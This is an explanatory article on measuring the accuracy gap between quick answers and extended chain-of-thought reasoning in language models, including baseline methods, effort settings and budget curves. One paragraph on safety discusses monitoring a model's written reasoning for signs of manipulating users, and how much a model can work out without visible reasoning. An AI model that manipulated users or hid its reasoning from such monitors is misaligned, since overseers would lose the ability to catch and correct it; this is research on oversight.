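# Measuring the gap between quick answers and extended reasoning in AI systems

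## Quick answers, extended reasoning and the difference between them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question immediately or first write out its reasoning, which may run from a few lines to many thousands of words. A quick answer has no written reasoning before it. Extended reasoning is a long stretch of written reasoning before the answer, usually in a mode that the developer has trained into the model. Extended reasoning is often far more accurate on mathematics, programming and other problems with many steps. The size of the difference depends on the model, the questions and the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows, and people who build, buy and oversee AI systems interpret it differently.

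### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, set out the standard design, the decoder-only transformer. The network turns every token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of L layers. In each layer an operation called attention brings to each position information from the positions before it, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. From the last position in the top layer the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the stack is a forward pass, and it produces one token. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest, appends it to the text and runs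 the network again on the longer text:

x₍ₙ₊₁₎ ~ p( · | x₁, …, xₙ), then x₍ₙ₊₂₎ ~ p( · | x₁, …, xₙ, x₍ₙ₊₁₎), and so on.

Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. In a model with L layers, the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass therefore has length L. A longer question adds more parallel computation but doesn't lengthen this chain. Writing out intermediate steps allows a longer chain, because each token the model produces is fed back in as input. The next pass can start from a result that took all L layers to compute, so after T tokens the chain can be roughly T × L layers long.

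Suppose someone makes a hundred swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ended up. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time, while a model that answers at once has to fit the whole series into its fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on composing permutations, which is a task of this kind, and on repeated squaring and logic circuit evaluation, which theorists believe are just as sequential. With written steps, the networks succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, but without them they had to be very deep or failed altogether. Modular addition splits easily into parallel parts, and for its simplest case one layer was enough without written steps.

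The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is usually called a chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, which is roughly the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A long enough chain of thought takes them out of that class, and with no limit on its length a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can. Li and colleagues prove that T written steps are enough to compute any function that a circuit of T logic gates computes, but that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compare each intermediate token to a recurrent state, a memory carried from one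 pass through the model to the next.

These theorems concern what the network could compute with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training finds such a setting, or that a given school problem needs more than L steps in sequence. Large models answer many school problems correctly in one pass.

### From a prompt to a trained mode

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their reasoning by putting eight worked examples before the question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. It was larger on harder problems and small or negative on single-step problems. Two control experiments bear on the serial account above. Accuracy stayed near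 its original level when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Dots add tokens but carry no intermediate result back to the model's first layer, so on that account they should help little.

The worked examples were optional. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and an OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

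Before o1, users had to ask for the reasoning. OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), having trained the model by reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought. Its accuracy rose steadily as it used more computation before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

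*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) then described a training method. To train a first version, R1-Zero, the developers rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. They gave the model no human-written reasoning to copy. During training, accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the responses grew steadily longer. Partway through, the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. Neither this result nor the o1 result isolates the effect of writing more, because the o1 result compares two different models and this one compares a model before and after training.

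A trained habit of this kind, with the reasoning kept separate from the answer, is now called a reasoning mode. Most commercial models have one, along with an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons. OpenAI lists effort values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", and says a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a single problem. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Thinking* describes effort as soft guidance and the maximum token count as a strict limit. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the hard limit cuts off the output without changing how much reasoning the model attempts, so a response that reaches the limit can be truncated or empty. If an evaluator marks such responses wrong, the score partly reflects the token limit.

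All three companies charge for reasoning tokens, and none of them shows customers the full reasoning. Outsiders can usually count the tokens but can read at most a summary of the reasoning.

Developers are losing the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI still accepted "none" as a reasoning setting for GPT-5.6, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it. Claude Opus 4.5 can run with reasoning off, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error when a developer tries to disable it.

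### The reasoning gap

Let A(B) be a model's accuracy on a set of questions when it may write up to B tokens of reasoning before its answer. B is the reasoning budget, and A(0) is the accuracy of quick answers. The reasoning gap is

G(B) = A(B) − A(0),

in percentage points, with the same model and the same questions on both sides. B is a ceiling, and the model may stop well short of it. The gap can also be negative: in the CommonsenseQA experiment it was −4.2 points.

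Claude Opus 4.5 makes a convenient example, because it accepts both an instruction to skip reasoning and an explicit token budget. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject both. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested it on 907 fairly easy competition problems in mathematics. For the quick answers he showed the model ten solved examples with answers alone, told it to reply with just the number, and wrote the word "Answer:" at the start of its reply. It got 45.2% right. With 12,000 tokens of reasoning it got 90.6% right. So

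G(12,000) = 90.6 − 45.2 = 45.4 points.

The model got about 410 problems right when it answered at once and about 822 with reasoning, a net gain of 412. It may also have got some problems wrong with reasoning that it got right at once, and the net figure does not show how many. Greenblatt ran the reasoning condition mainly to check his answer key, which he thinks is probably less than 98% accurate. Some of the 9.4% of problems marked wrong with reasoning will therefore be errors in the key, and the true gap may be slightly larger than the measured one.

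### What people use the gap for

One use of the gap is to help buyers decide whether the extra correct answers from reasoning are worth the added money and time to them. In the example, reasoning used at most 12,000 tokens per problem and added an average of 0.454 correct answers per problem, so each additional correct answer took at most about 26,400 reasoning tokens. For this purpose, A(0) has to come from the quick answers that the buyer's own product would give, with its own prompt, and B has to be a budget that the buyer would pay for.

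How the quick answer is obtained can change the conclusion. Many models write out some working even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, which raises the accuracy of their quick answers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Qwen4-Max, on 398 competition problems with its reasoning mode off. Prompting it to think step by step gained 2.7 points over simply asking for the answer (the requested baseline), and 16.0 points over starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few tokens (the forced baseline). The 2.7-point gain is the relevant one for a company whose product simply asks for a short answer.

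Ariel and colleagues also imagined a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and wants to give it to those that gain most. If the team's product asks for short answers, picking models by the forced baseline instead of the requested one lowers accuracy on that benchmark by 13 points per chosen model.

The gap also helps in estimating what a model can do. For this purpose, A(B) at a large budget matters most, and the gap shows how much a test of quick answers underestimates the model. A(0) should be the score from that test, and B should be large enough that more reasoning no longer helps. There is no particular reason to think that 12,000 tokens was enough for Opus 4.5 on the hardest of the 907 problems. OpenAI advises developers starting out with its reasoning models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

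Estimates of this kind often use the terms elicitation and saturation. Elicitation is the prompting, training, tools and budget that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. In an early example, the sentence that Kojima and colleagues added roughly quadrupled a model's score without changing the model. A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. GSM8K was saturated by September 2024, when OpenAI wrote that leading models did too well on it to be distinguished by their scores.

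Saturation distorts the gap as well as the scores. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed 100 − A(0). A model whose quick answers are 95% correct on an easy test can show a gap of at most 5 percentage points, even if extended reasoning would triple its score on harder problems.

The remaining use is in safety. When OpenAI released o1, it argued that a hidden chain of thought gives developers something to monitor, for example for signs that a model is manipulating a user, provided that the text is legible and faithful to what the model is doing. This monitoring can catch only reasoning that appears in the text, so overseers want to know how much a model can work out without writing anything. A(0) is the important term for them, and a large gap is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the model needs to write out its reasoning.

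Asking a model for a quick answer is not enough, because it may still write out some working, so the evaluator has to force it to answer without any. The evaluator should then give the model every other advantage, because the concern is the most it could do without visible reasoning. When Greenblatt put a meaningless count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's accuracy on quick answers rose from 45.2% to 51.0%. Stating the problem five times gave 51.2%. Announcing the count in the prompt but leaving it out gave only 45.8%, so the improvement came from the extra tokens rather than the wording. The dots used in 2022 had no such effect, and the oldest model in which Greenblatt could measure a benefit from repetition was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024.

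With the higher figure for quick answers, the gap on the 907 problems shrinks from 45.4 to 39.4 points, and Opus 4.5 solves about half of them with no written reasoning. With a long reasoning budget, it can solve most of the rest. The quick-answer figure can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of thinking, because the problems rely heavily on arithmetic and Greenblatt notes that his results are consistent with the extra tokens helping only with arithmetic.

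## How evaluators obtain a quick answer

To measure A(0), an evaluator can ask for the answer alone, switch off the reasoning mode, or write the start of the answer and stop the model a few tokens later. These methods can give very different scores. Two studies tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.8% with the reasoning mode on and 82.9% with it off, a gap of about 10 points. Ariel and colleagues used only the 398 problems with numeric answers and measured 92.9% in the reasoning mode and 28.3% when they started the answer themselves, a gap of about 65 points.

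### Asking for the answer alone

To get the requested baseline, the evaluator adds a sentence such as "Give only the final answer, without any working" and scores whatever the model returns. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons between direct answers and a prompting strategy, and only four constrained the direct answer. The others asked for the final answer, posed the question with no instruction about working, or showed examples with answers alone, as Wei and colleagues did in 2022.

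To find out how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of up to 35 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of logic and language tasks), and HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages). Each model answered every question in three ways: with a chain of thought, when asked for only the answer, and with the start of the answer already written for it. Small changes in wording affect scores, so the researchers repeated the tests with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged each model's gain across them.

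One MATH-500 question asks, in effect, what to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. Asked for the answer without working, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model first explained the reciprocal rule and then gave 3/2, using 84 tokens. Given the start of an answer, it wrote "10 × 3/2" in 12 tokens, which is wrong. With a chain of thought, it answered correctly in 218 tokens. A table of scores would list the 84-token reply as a direct answer, even though it includes an explanation.

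The researchers call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, and they write w for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. The average w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A language model judge then read 2,525 of the requested answers. At most 1% of the short ones contained a step that the question had not already stated. Among the long ones, 63% contained such a step on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, while most of the rest only added text such as a restatement of the question. So w is close to an upper limit on how often a model reasons. Qwen4-Max, the commercial model in the earlier example, reasoned about as often as its w allows. It gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 problems, and all 80 of its long answers that the judge read contained reasoning.

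The result also depends heavily on one sentence of the prompt. Almost every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade working under any circumstances. Solved examples with bare answers worked much better than the prohibition. Five of them cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, which supports Greenblatt's decision to show Claude Opus 4.5 ten.

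When asked for a quick answer, models wrote at length more often on questions that other models tended to get wrong. A baseline obtained this way therefore contains the most unwanted reasoning on the questions where one would expect reasoning to help most.

### Switching the reasoning mode off

In an open model such as Qwen3, the off switch for reasoning is a behaviour learned in training. *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and Bloem, 2026) describes the method. A pair of tags marks off a section for reasoning. In some training examples this section contains a long chain of thought, and in others it is empty and a short solution follows. A model trained this way learns to leave the section empty, but it can still write out its working afterwards. The short solutions in Cao and colleagues' own data come from GSM8K and include intermediate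 steps.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning in answers produced with reasoning turned off. They compared Qwen3-8B in its "no think" mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no reasoning mode, and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which models tend to use when they interrupt and correct themselves. The older model never used them. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off used them 646 times on MATH-500, 184 times on the 2024 AIME and 616 times on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its AIME answers with reasoning off averaged 4,062 tokens, which is too long to count as quick, and 24% were correct. With reasoning on, they averaged 11,395 tokens and 63% were correct.

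The prompt in the paper's worked example asks the model to reason step by step, which weakens this evidence a little because some of the length comes from following that instruction. That would also explain why the "no think" score of 82.9% on MATH-500 almost equals the 83.1% that Ariel and colleagues got from the same model with a chain-of-thought prompt. The self-correcting words are better evidence of a leak, although they were rare. The reasoning mode produced 83,703 of them on MATH-500, about 130 times as many as the "no think" mode. Wang and colleagues also reduced the leak by training on more data and by adding a first phase of pure reasoning examples before the mixed ones. With these changes, the average "no think" reply on MATH-500 fell from 1,086 tokens to 586, with accuracy almost unchanged.

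Newer models have the same problem. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 42.4% with reasoning off and 40.9% with it on, but these scores don't show that it gains nothing from reasoning, because with reasoning off it still wrote about 5,500 tokens per question, and about 12,800 on the 2025 AIME. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B wrote only 915 tokens per question with reasoning off and scored 27.0%, against 51.5% with it on. Comparing the two models' gaps would mostly compare how well turning reasoning off works in each model.

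How well a switch works also depends on the form of the question. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions and had a judge model mark each reply that contained a visible inference step. Five human readers agreed with the judge on 98.8% of a sample.

| Question form | Replies with visible reasoning, mode off | Mode off, plus a strict request for the answer alone |
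|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The open-ended questions were GSM8K and MATH problems, so they differed from the others in subject as well as form. To separate the effects of subject and form, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numeric answers and tested them on one model, Qwen3-32B. The share of replies with visible reasoning was 87% in the original form, 37% when the model was given an answer and asked whether it was correct, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself. On open-ended questions, the strict request lowered accuracy by about 15 points across the five models whose reasoning could be fully disabled, presumably because much of the accuracy in the "off" condition had come from written working.

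### Which models still have an off switch

According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 did not support "none", the setting that turns reasoning off, and GPT-5.1 used it by default. A year later, OpenAI's strongest models no longer offer the setting, but some cheaper ones still do. The table combines the GPT-6.2 and Claude settings already mentioned with those in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's *Configuring thinking*.

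| Model | Can a developer switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, the lowest setting is "low" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | In part: one setting removes the reasoning before the reply, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |

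GPT-6 Sol lets users turn reasoning off by selecting "none", but OpenAI removed that option in GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's flagship model doesn't allow this either, as Ariel and colleagues report from its documentation. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max still does, so they could use it as the commercial example in their study.

If a model has no switch for turning off reasoning, an evaluator can still ask it to answer directly, but the request may have little effect. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage reasoning, but warns that the phrase is unreliable on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. Such a model can return a bare number after long hidden reasoning, so the evaluator also has to check the number of reasoning tokens. Ariel and colleagues did this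 for Qwen4-Max and found that the provider had billed no reasoning tokens.

### Starting the answer and cutting the model off

Forcing works because the network processes a prefill, an opening that the evaluator writes into the reply, the same way it processes an opening it produced itself.

Ariel and colleagues reused the prompt from the requested baseline, which told the model to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command common in mathematics. They then began the reply with the opening of the box, so the next token had to be part of the answer. The model could add at most 16 tokens, enough for the longest correct answer among the MATH-500 problems they used. On HotpotQA they allowed 64, because some answers are long names. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, the model also had to stop as soon as it closed the box. Other researchers use a similar technique to interrupt a model partway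 through its reasoning and see what it would answer then.

Evaluators need both a token limit and a prefill. A token limit alone is not enough for a reasoning model because, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains, the hidden reasoning can use up the limit before any answer appears. If evaluators use only a prefill, the model can keep writing. Lei and colleagues prefilled "The answer is" and an open box without a tight token limit, and some replies gave an answer, explained it and then gave another. Some put the reasoning inside the box.

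The evaluator also needs an interface that accepts a prefill. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has one, and Alibaba and Mistral offer one for their hosted models. Lei and colleagues prefilled only the four open-weight models in their study, not GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

### What changes with the baseline

On MATH-500, the open-weight models got 38.0% of questions right when their requested answers were long. On the same questions, they got 17.7% right with forced answers and 46.9% with a chain of thought, so the long requested answers were much closer in accuracy to chain-of-thought answers than to forced ones. Short requested answers were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

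A model that reasons in its requested answers has less left to gain from being told to reason. This is why Qwen4-Max's gain over requested answers looked so small. Because models differ so much in w, the effect also changes their order. For about one pair of models in five (20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard), the model that gained more under one baseline gained less under the other. Chance variation between prompts can't explain this, since 92% to 96% of pairs kept the same order between two random templates under the same baseline. Not all the reversals were near-ties, since 50 of the 314 pairs on MATH-500 that differed by more than 5 points under both baselines changed order. Results were similar for six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, where 9 of 45 comparisons were reversed.

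The forced baseline was much less sensitive than the requested baseline to how the prompt asked for the answer. Changing only the wording of that request reversed 1% of GSM8K pairs under the forced baseline and 13% under the requested one.

Some published findings depend on whether evaluators request a quick answer or force one. Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models gain more from a chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the finding held in seven series with requested answers but in only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced ones. The direction of an effect can also change. On GSM8K, showing five examples with bare answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with requested answers but raised it by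 2.9 points with forced ones. Accuracy on requested answers fell because the examples stopped most models from writing out the working that had been helping them.

### Correcting one baseline for the other

Since long requested answers score roughly like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, an evaluator who knows w can estimate one gain from the other. Let C be accuracy with a chain of thought, F forced accuracy and R requested accuracy. If the resemblance were exact, R would be a weighted average:

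R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and the gain over the requested baseline would be

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max on the MATH-500 problems, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0 points, so the formula gives a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points. On a sample of BIG-Bench Hard questions, the same model had C = 92.0%, F = 75.9% and w = 0.39, so the formula gives 0.61 × 16.1 = 9.8 points. The measured gain was 8.0 points.

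The formula is attractive because w takes very little work to measure. It requires only the lengths of the replies, with no answer key, and 50 questions were enough for a good estimate on the mathematics benchmarks. Judged against the order of gains over requested answers, the uncorrected forced gains put 84 of 406 pairs of models in the wrong order on MATH-500, while the corrected gains misordered only 24. The correction helped less on GSM8K, where it reduced the number of misordered pairs from 83 to 48.

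The formula gives a rougher estimate of any single model's gain. In the median open-weight model on MATH-500, long requested answers closed only 47% of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy. The formula assumes they close all of it, so it probably underestimates the gain for a typical model.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, which the researchers had held back until their other analyses were complete. Length is a poor sign of reasoning there, because a long answer may just be a long name. Only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained any reasoning. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help, since only 13% of the answers with reasoning were that long.

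The gains to be corrected were also small. On HotpotQA, a chain of thought added a median of 0.7 points over forced answers, so small differences between the baselines, unrelated to reasoning, were enough to reorder the models. The average gain was positive over requested answers (0.9 points) but negative over forced ones (−1.3 points). Because 1 − w lies between 0 and 1, the formula can shrink a gain but cannot change its sign.

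### The case against forcing

Forcing removes written reasoning, but it may also put the model in an unfamiliar position. A model that has learned to work towards an answer must instead continue one that has already been started. If this unfamiliarity lowers its score, the forced baseline understates how well the model can answer without written reasoning, and the measured gap is too large.

Lei and colleagues provide the main evidence for this. In the four models that they prefilled, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% with reasoning switched off to 32.8% with the prefill. Most of this drop is weak evidence about unfamiliarity, because nearly every reply with reasoning switched off still contained written reasoning, which the prefill removed. The yes-or-no questions provide better evidence. Almost no reply to a strict request for the answer alone contained visible reasoning,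 yet the prefill still scored 9.3 points lower than the strict request. Loss of written reasoning can't account for that gap, though part of it may come from the scoring, which counted only the first box, even if the model left it empty or corrected itself afterwards.

Ariel and colleagues, by contrast, found that forcing answers did no harm in their median model. Short requested answers scored 0.1 points below forced answers to the same questions on MATH-500 and 3.4 points below on GSM8K. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did far better when forced. On MATH-500, it scored 36.2% when asked for a bare answer and 50.7% when its answer was started for it with an open box. It almost never wrote out its working when asked for a bare answer. The reason for the gain is unclear, but it shows that requested answers can also understate how well a model can answer immediately.

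Careless scoring can produce a false loss larger than any of these effects. On BIG-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 19.8% on forced answers when only the exact format counted as correct, and 65.8% when correct answers in other forms also counted, such as the text of an option instead of its letter. An evaluator who used only the strict scorer would have concluded that the model could hardly answer without reasoning.

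On this evidence, forcing sometimes lowers a model's score by several points and sometimes raises it by several, and the size of the change varies by model and question form. These changes are small compared with the 50 points or more that written reasoning can add to a supposedly quick answer in mathematics. On yes-or-no questions, a strict request already removes nearly all the visible reasoning, so forcing helps little, and distortion seems a larger risk than leftover reasoning.

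### Choosing a baseline

A company whose product asks for short answers needs the requested baseline, and should also record w. In the earlier example, choosing models by their gains over forced answers lost 13 points per chosen model. The loss from the opposite mistake is smaller on the mathematics and logic benchmarks, where a team that deploys with forced answers but chooses by gains over requested ones loses another 2.4 to 3.0 points. A team that doesn't yet know how it will deploy can split its trial, scoring half the questions under each baseline. On GSM8K, this limited the loss to at most 1.8 points under either form of deployment, compared with 2.8 for the better single-baseline trial.

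The forced baseline is the right one for estimating how much a model can work out without writing, provided that the evaluator guards against unfamiliarity with the format. Solved examples that show only the answer make the format familiar, and they raised forced accuracy by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 5.7 on BIG-Bench Hard. The scorer should accept correct answers in any form. It also helps to compare short requested answers with forced answers to the same questions. If the requested ones score clearly higher, the prefill is probably lowering the model's accuracy, and the forced score is too low.

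There is no single correct baseline for comparing how much different models gain from reasoning. Researchers should report both baselines, or at least how they obtained the direct answer and each model's w.

These methods don't work on a flagship model whose reasoning can't be turned off and whose provider doesn't accept prefill. The evaluator can set the lowest effort, ask for only the answer and count the reasoning tokens. Keeping only the replies with no reasoning tokens would not give A(0) for the whole test, because models tend to skip reasoning on easier questions. The score across all replies is best described as accuracy at low effort, reported with the average number of reasoning tokens. It is a point on the curve A(B) at some small budget, so A(0) remains unmeasured.

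## How accuracy changes as the reasoning budget grows

The curve A(B) runs from quick answers to extended reasoning. To draw it, an evaluator scores one model on the same questions at several reasoning budgets. The evaluator has to decide how to limit the reasoning and how to score a run that reaches the limit without an answer. Either decision can change a score by tens of points.

### Drawing the curve

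The method that takes the least compute is to let the model reason to the end once on each question, save the text, and cut it at several lengths. At each cut, the evaluator closes the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, a technique called forced answering. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, 2026) used it on Qwen3-14B with 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. If a run had finished before the cut, they kept its answer.

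| Token limit | Accuracy, all questions | Runs still unfinished | Accuracy, unfinished runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 100% | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% | 5.8% | 51.7% |

Without a limit, the model scored 76.8%. The reasoning gap G(8,192) is therefore 26.2 points, and most of it comes from the first 2,048 tokens. The first 512 tokens add 9.6 points, the next 1,536 add 10.8, and the 6,144 after that add only 5.8. The curve flattens partly because 69% of the runs had finished by 2,048 tokens, so a higher limit could change the answers to only the other 31%.

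Forced answers seem to reflect the reasoning that precedes them. When Carlon and colleagues replayed a model's finished reasoning and forced an answer, that answer matched the model's own at least 98.3% of the time. When they swapped in equally long reasoning about a different question, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 17.8 points.

An evaluator can instead mark every unfinished run wrong, which produces a very different curve. In a further set of runs on the same 500 questions, only 18.2% had finished with the right answer by 512 tokens, while forced answering gave 59.7%. Under the strict rule, the 512-token limit appears to lower accuracy by 58.6 points compared with unlimited reasoning. Of these, 41.5 points come from giving unfinished runs no credit, and 17.1 from reasoning the model had not yet done. At 2,048 tokens, the two parts are 14.1 and 4.7 points. The strict rule suits a company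 whose product discards late replies, but it greatly underestimates what the model has worked out by a given point.

### Hard limits, announced limits and effort settings

The limits in the table are hard limits, which cut the model off without warning. Evaluators also use trained effort settings and announced limits, where the prompt states how many tokens the model may use.

Stating a token limit in the prompt has little effect on how long Qwen3-14B's responses are. Carlon and colleagues told the model to use at most 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from GPQA. The median run was about 3,740 tokens long with the smallest limit and 3,925 with the largest, compared with about 4,490 when the prompt mentioned no limit. When told to use at most 512 tokens, the model did so in only 1.9% of runs.

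Giving a model a specific token limit seems to add almost nothing to the effect of mentioning that its budget is limited. On MMLU-Pro, the median run was 1,083 tokens with no instruction, 900 with a stated limit of 512, and 874 when the prompt mentioned a limited budget but gave no figure. Asking for very concise reasoning and a quick usable answer cut it to 679. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the announced limit from the network's internal activations. These could usually identify the limit at the end of the prompt, but mostly did no better than chance once the reasoning had begun. An evaluator who plots accuracy against the announced limit would therefore be using a number that has little effect on the model's reasoning.

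Effort settings change how long models reason, but developers implement them differently. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects the published methods. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow a keyword in the prompt. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, and Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling using a numerical effort value with a penalty for each token. "High" in one model has no fixed relation to "high" in another, so accuracy curves plotted against effort are comparable within a model, but comparing them across models also requires the number of tokens used.

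### Comparing runs at the same stopping point

Suppose a model at low effort finishes in 400 tokens and gets more questions right than the same model at high effort cut off at 400 tokens. The low-effort reasoning may be better, or it may have reached a conclusion while the high-effort reasoning was still unfinished. A plot of final accuracy against length can't distinguish between these explanations.

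Carlon and colleagues compared low and high effort at matched reasoning lengths. For each question, they cut the high-effort run at the length where the low-effort run ended and forced an answer from both. They did this with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, then repeated it with medium effort in place of low. The lower effort was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. The method favours the lower effort, because the stopping point is always where its own run ended.

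The researchers therefore also compared the runs at a fixed 512 tokens, where the lower effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of that lead, 3.4 to 15.8 points, came from questions that the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Questions that neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points. So low effort beats truncated high effort mainly because it finishes sooner. High effort can still be more accurate when it is allowed to finish, but cutting it short is a poor way to save tokens.

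Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise raised its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points, 2.5 of which came from questions where neither the concise run nor the ordinary run had finished reasoning. Some of that 2.5-point gain arose because the instruction was still in the prompt when the model answered. When both runs used the same prompt for the answer, the concise runs' accuracy on these questions was still 2.7 points higher, so the instruction had improved the unfinished reasoning as well as shortening it.

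### Why accuracy falls among unfinished runs

In the table above, accuracy on all questions rises by 26 points while accuracy on unfinished runs stays near 50%. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on all questions rose from 53.5% to 59.1% between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, but its accuracy on unfinished runs fell from 44.1% to 29.7%. The figures for unfinished runs alone could give the false impression that longer reasoning made the answers worse.

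Accuracy among unfinished runs can fall as the reasoning budget grows because runs on easy questions tend to finish early and correctly, which leaves the hard ones. Suppose three of four unfinished runs would give the right answer if stopped now, an accuracy of 75%. If two of those three then finish, accuracy among the remaining two runs falls to 50%, although no answer has changed.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give a formula that separates the two effects. Let c(T) be 1 if a forced answer at T tokens is correct and 0 if not, let τ be the length at which a run ends, and let M(T) be the average of c(T) over runs that are still going at T. For a later point T′,

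M(T′) − M(T) = E[c(T′) − c(T) | τ ≥ T′] + ( E[c(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[c(T) | τ ≥ T] ).

The first term compares the same runs at T and T′, so it measures how the extra reasoning changed their accuracy. The term in brackets measures the effect of runs dropping out. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, accuracy among unfinished MATH-500 runs fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Runs that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but dropouts lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell by 4.4 points because a 24.4-point loss from dropouts outweighed a 20.0-point improvement. Zhou and colleagues found the same signs in all eleven combinations of model and setting they tried, although in the one that ran to 16,384 tokens the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

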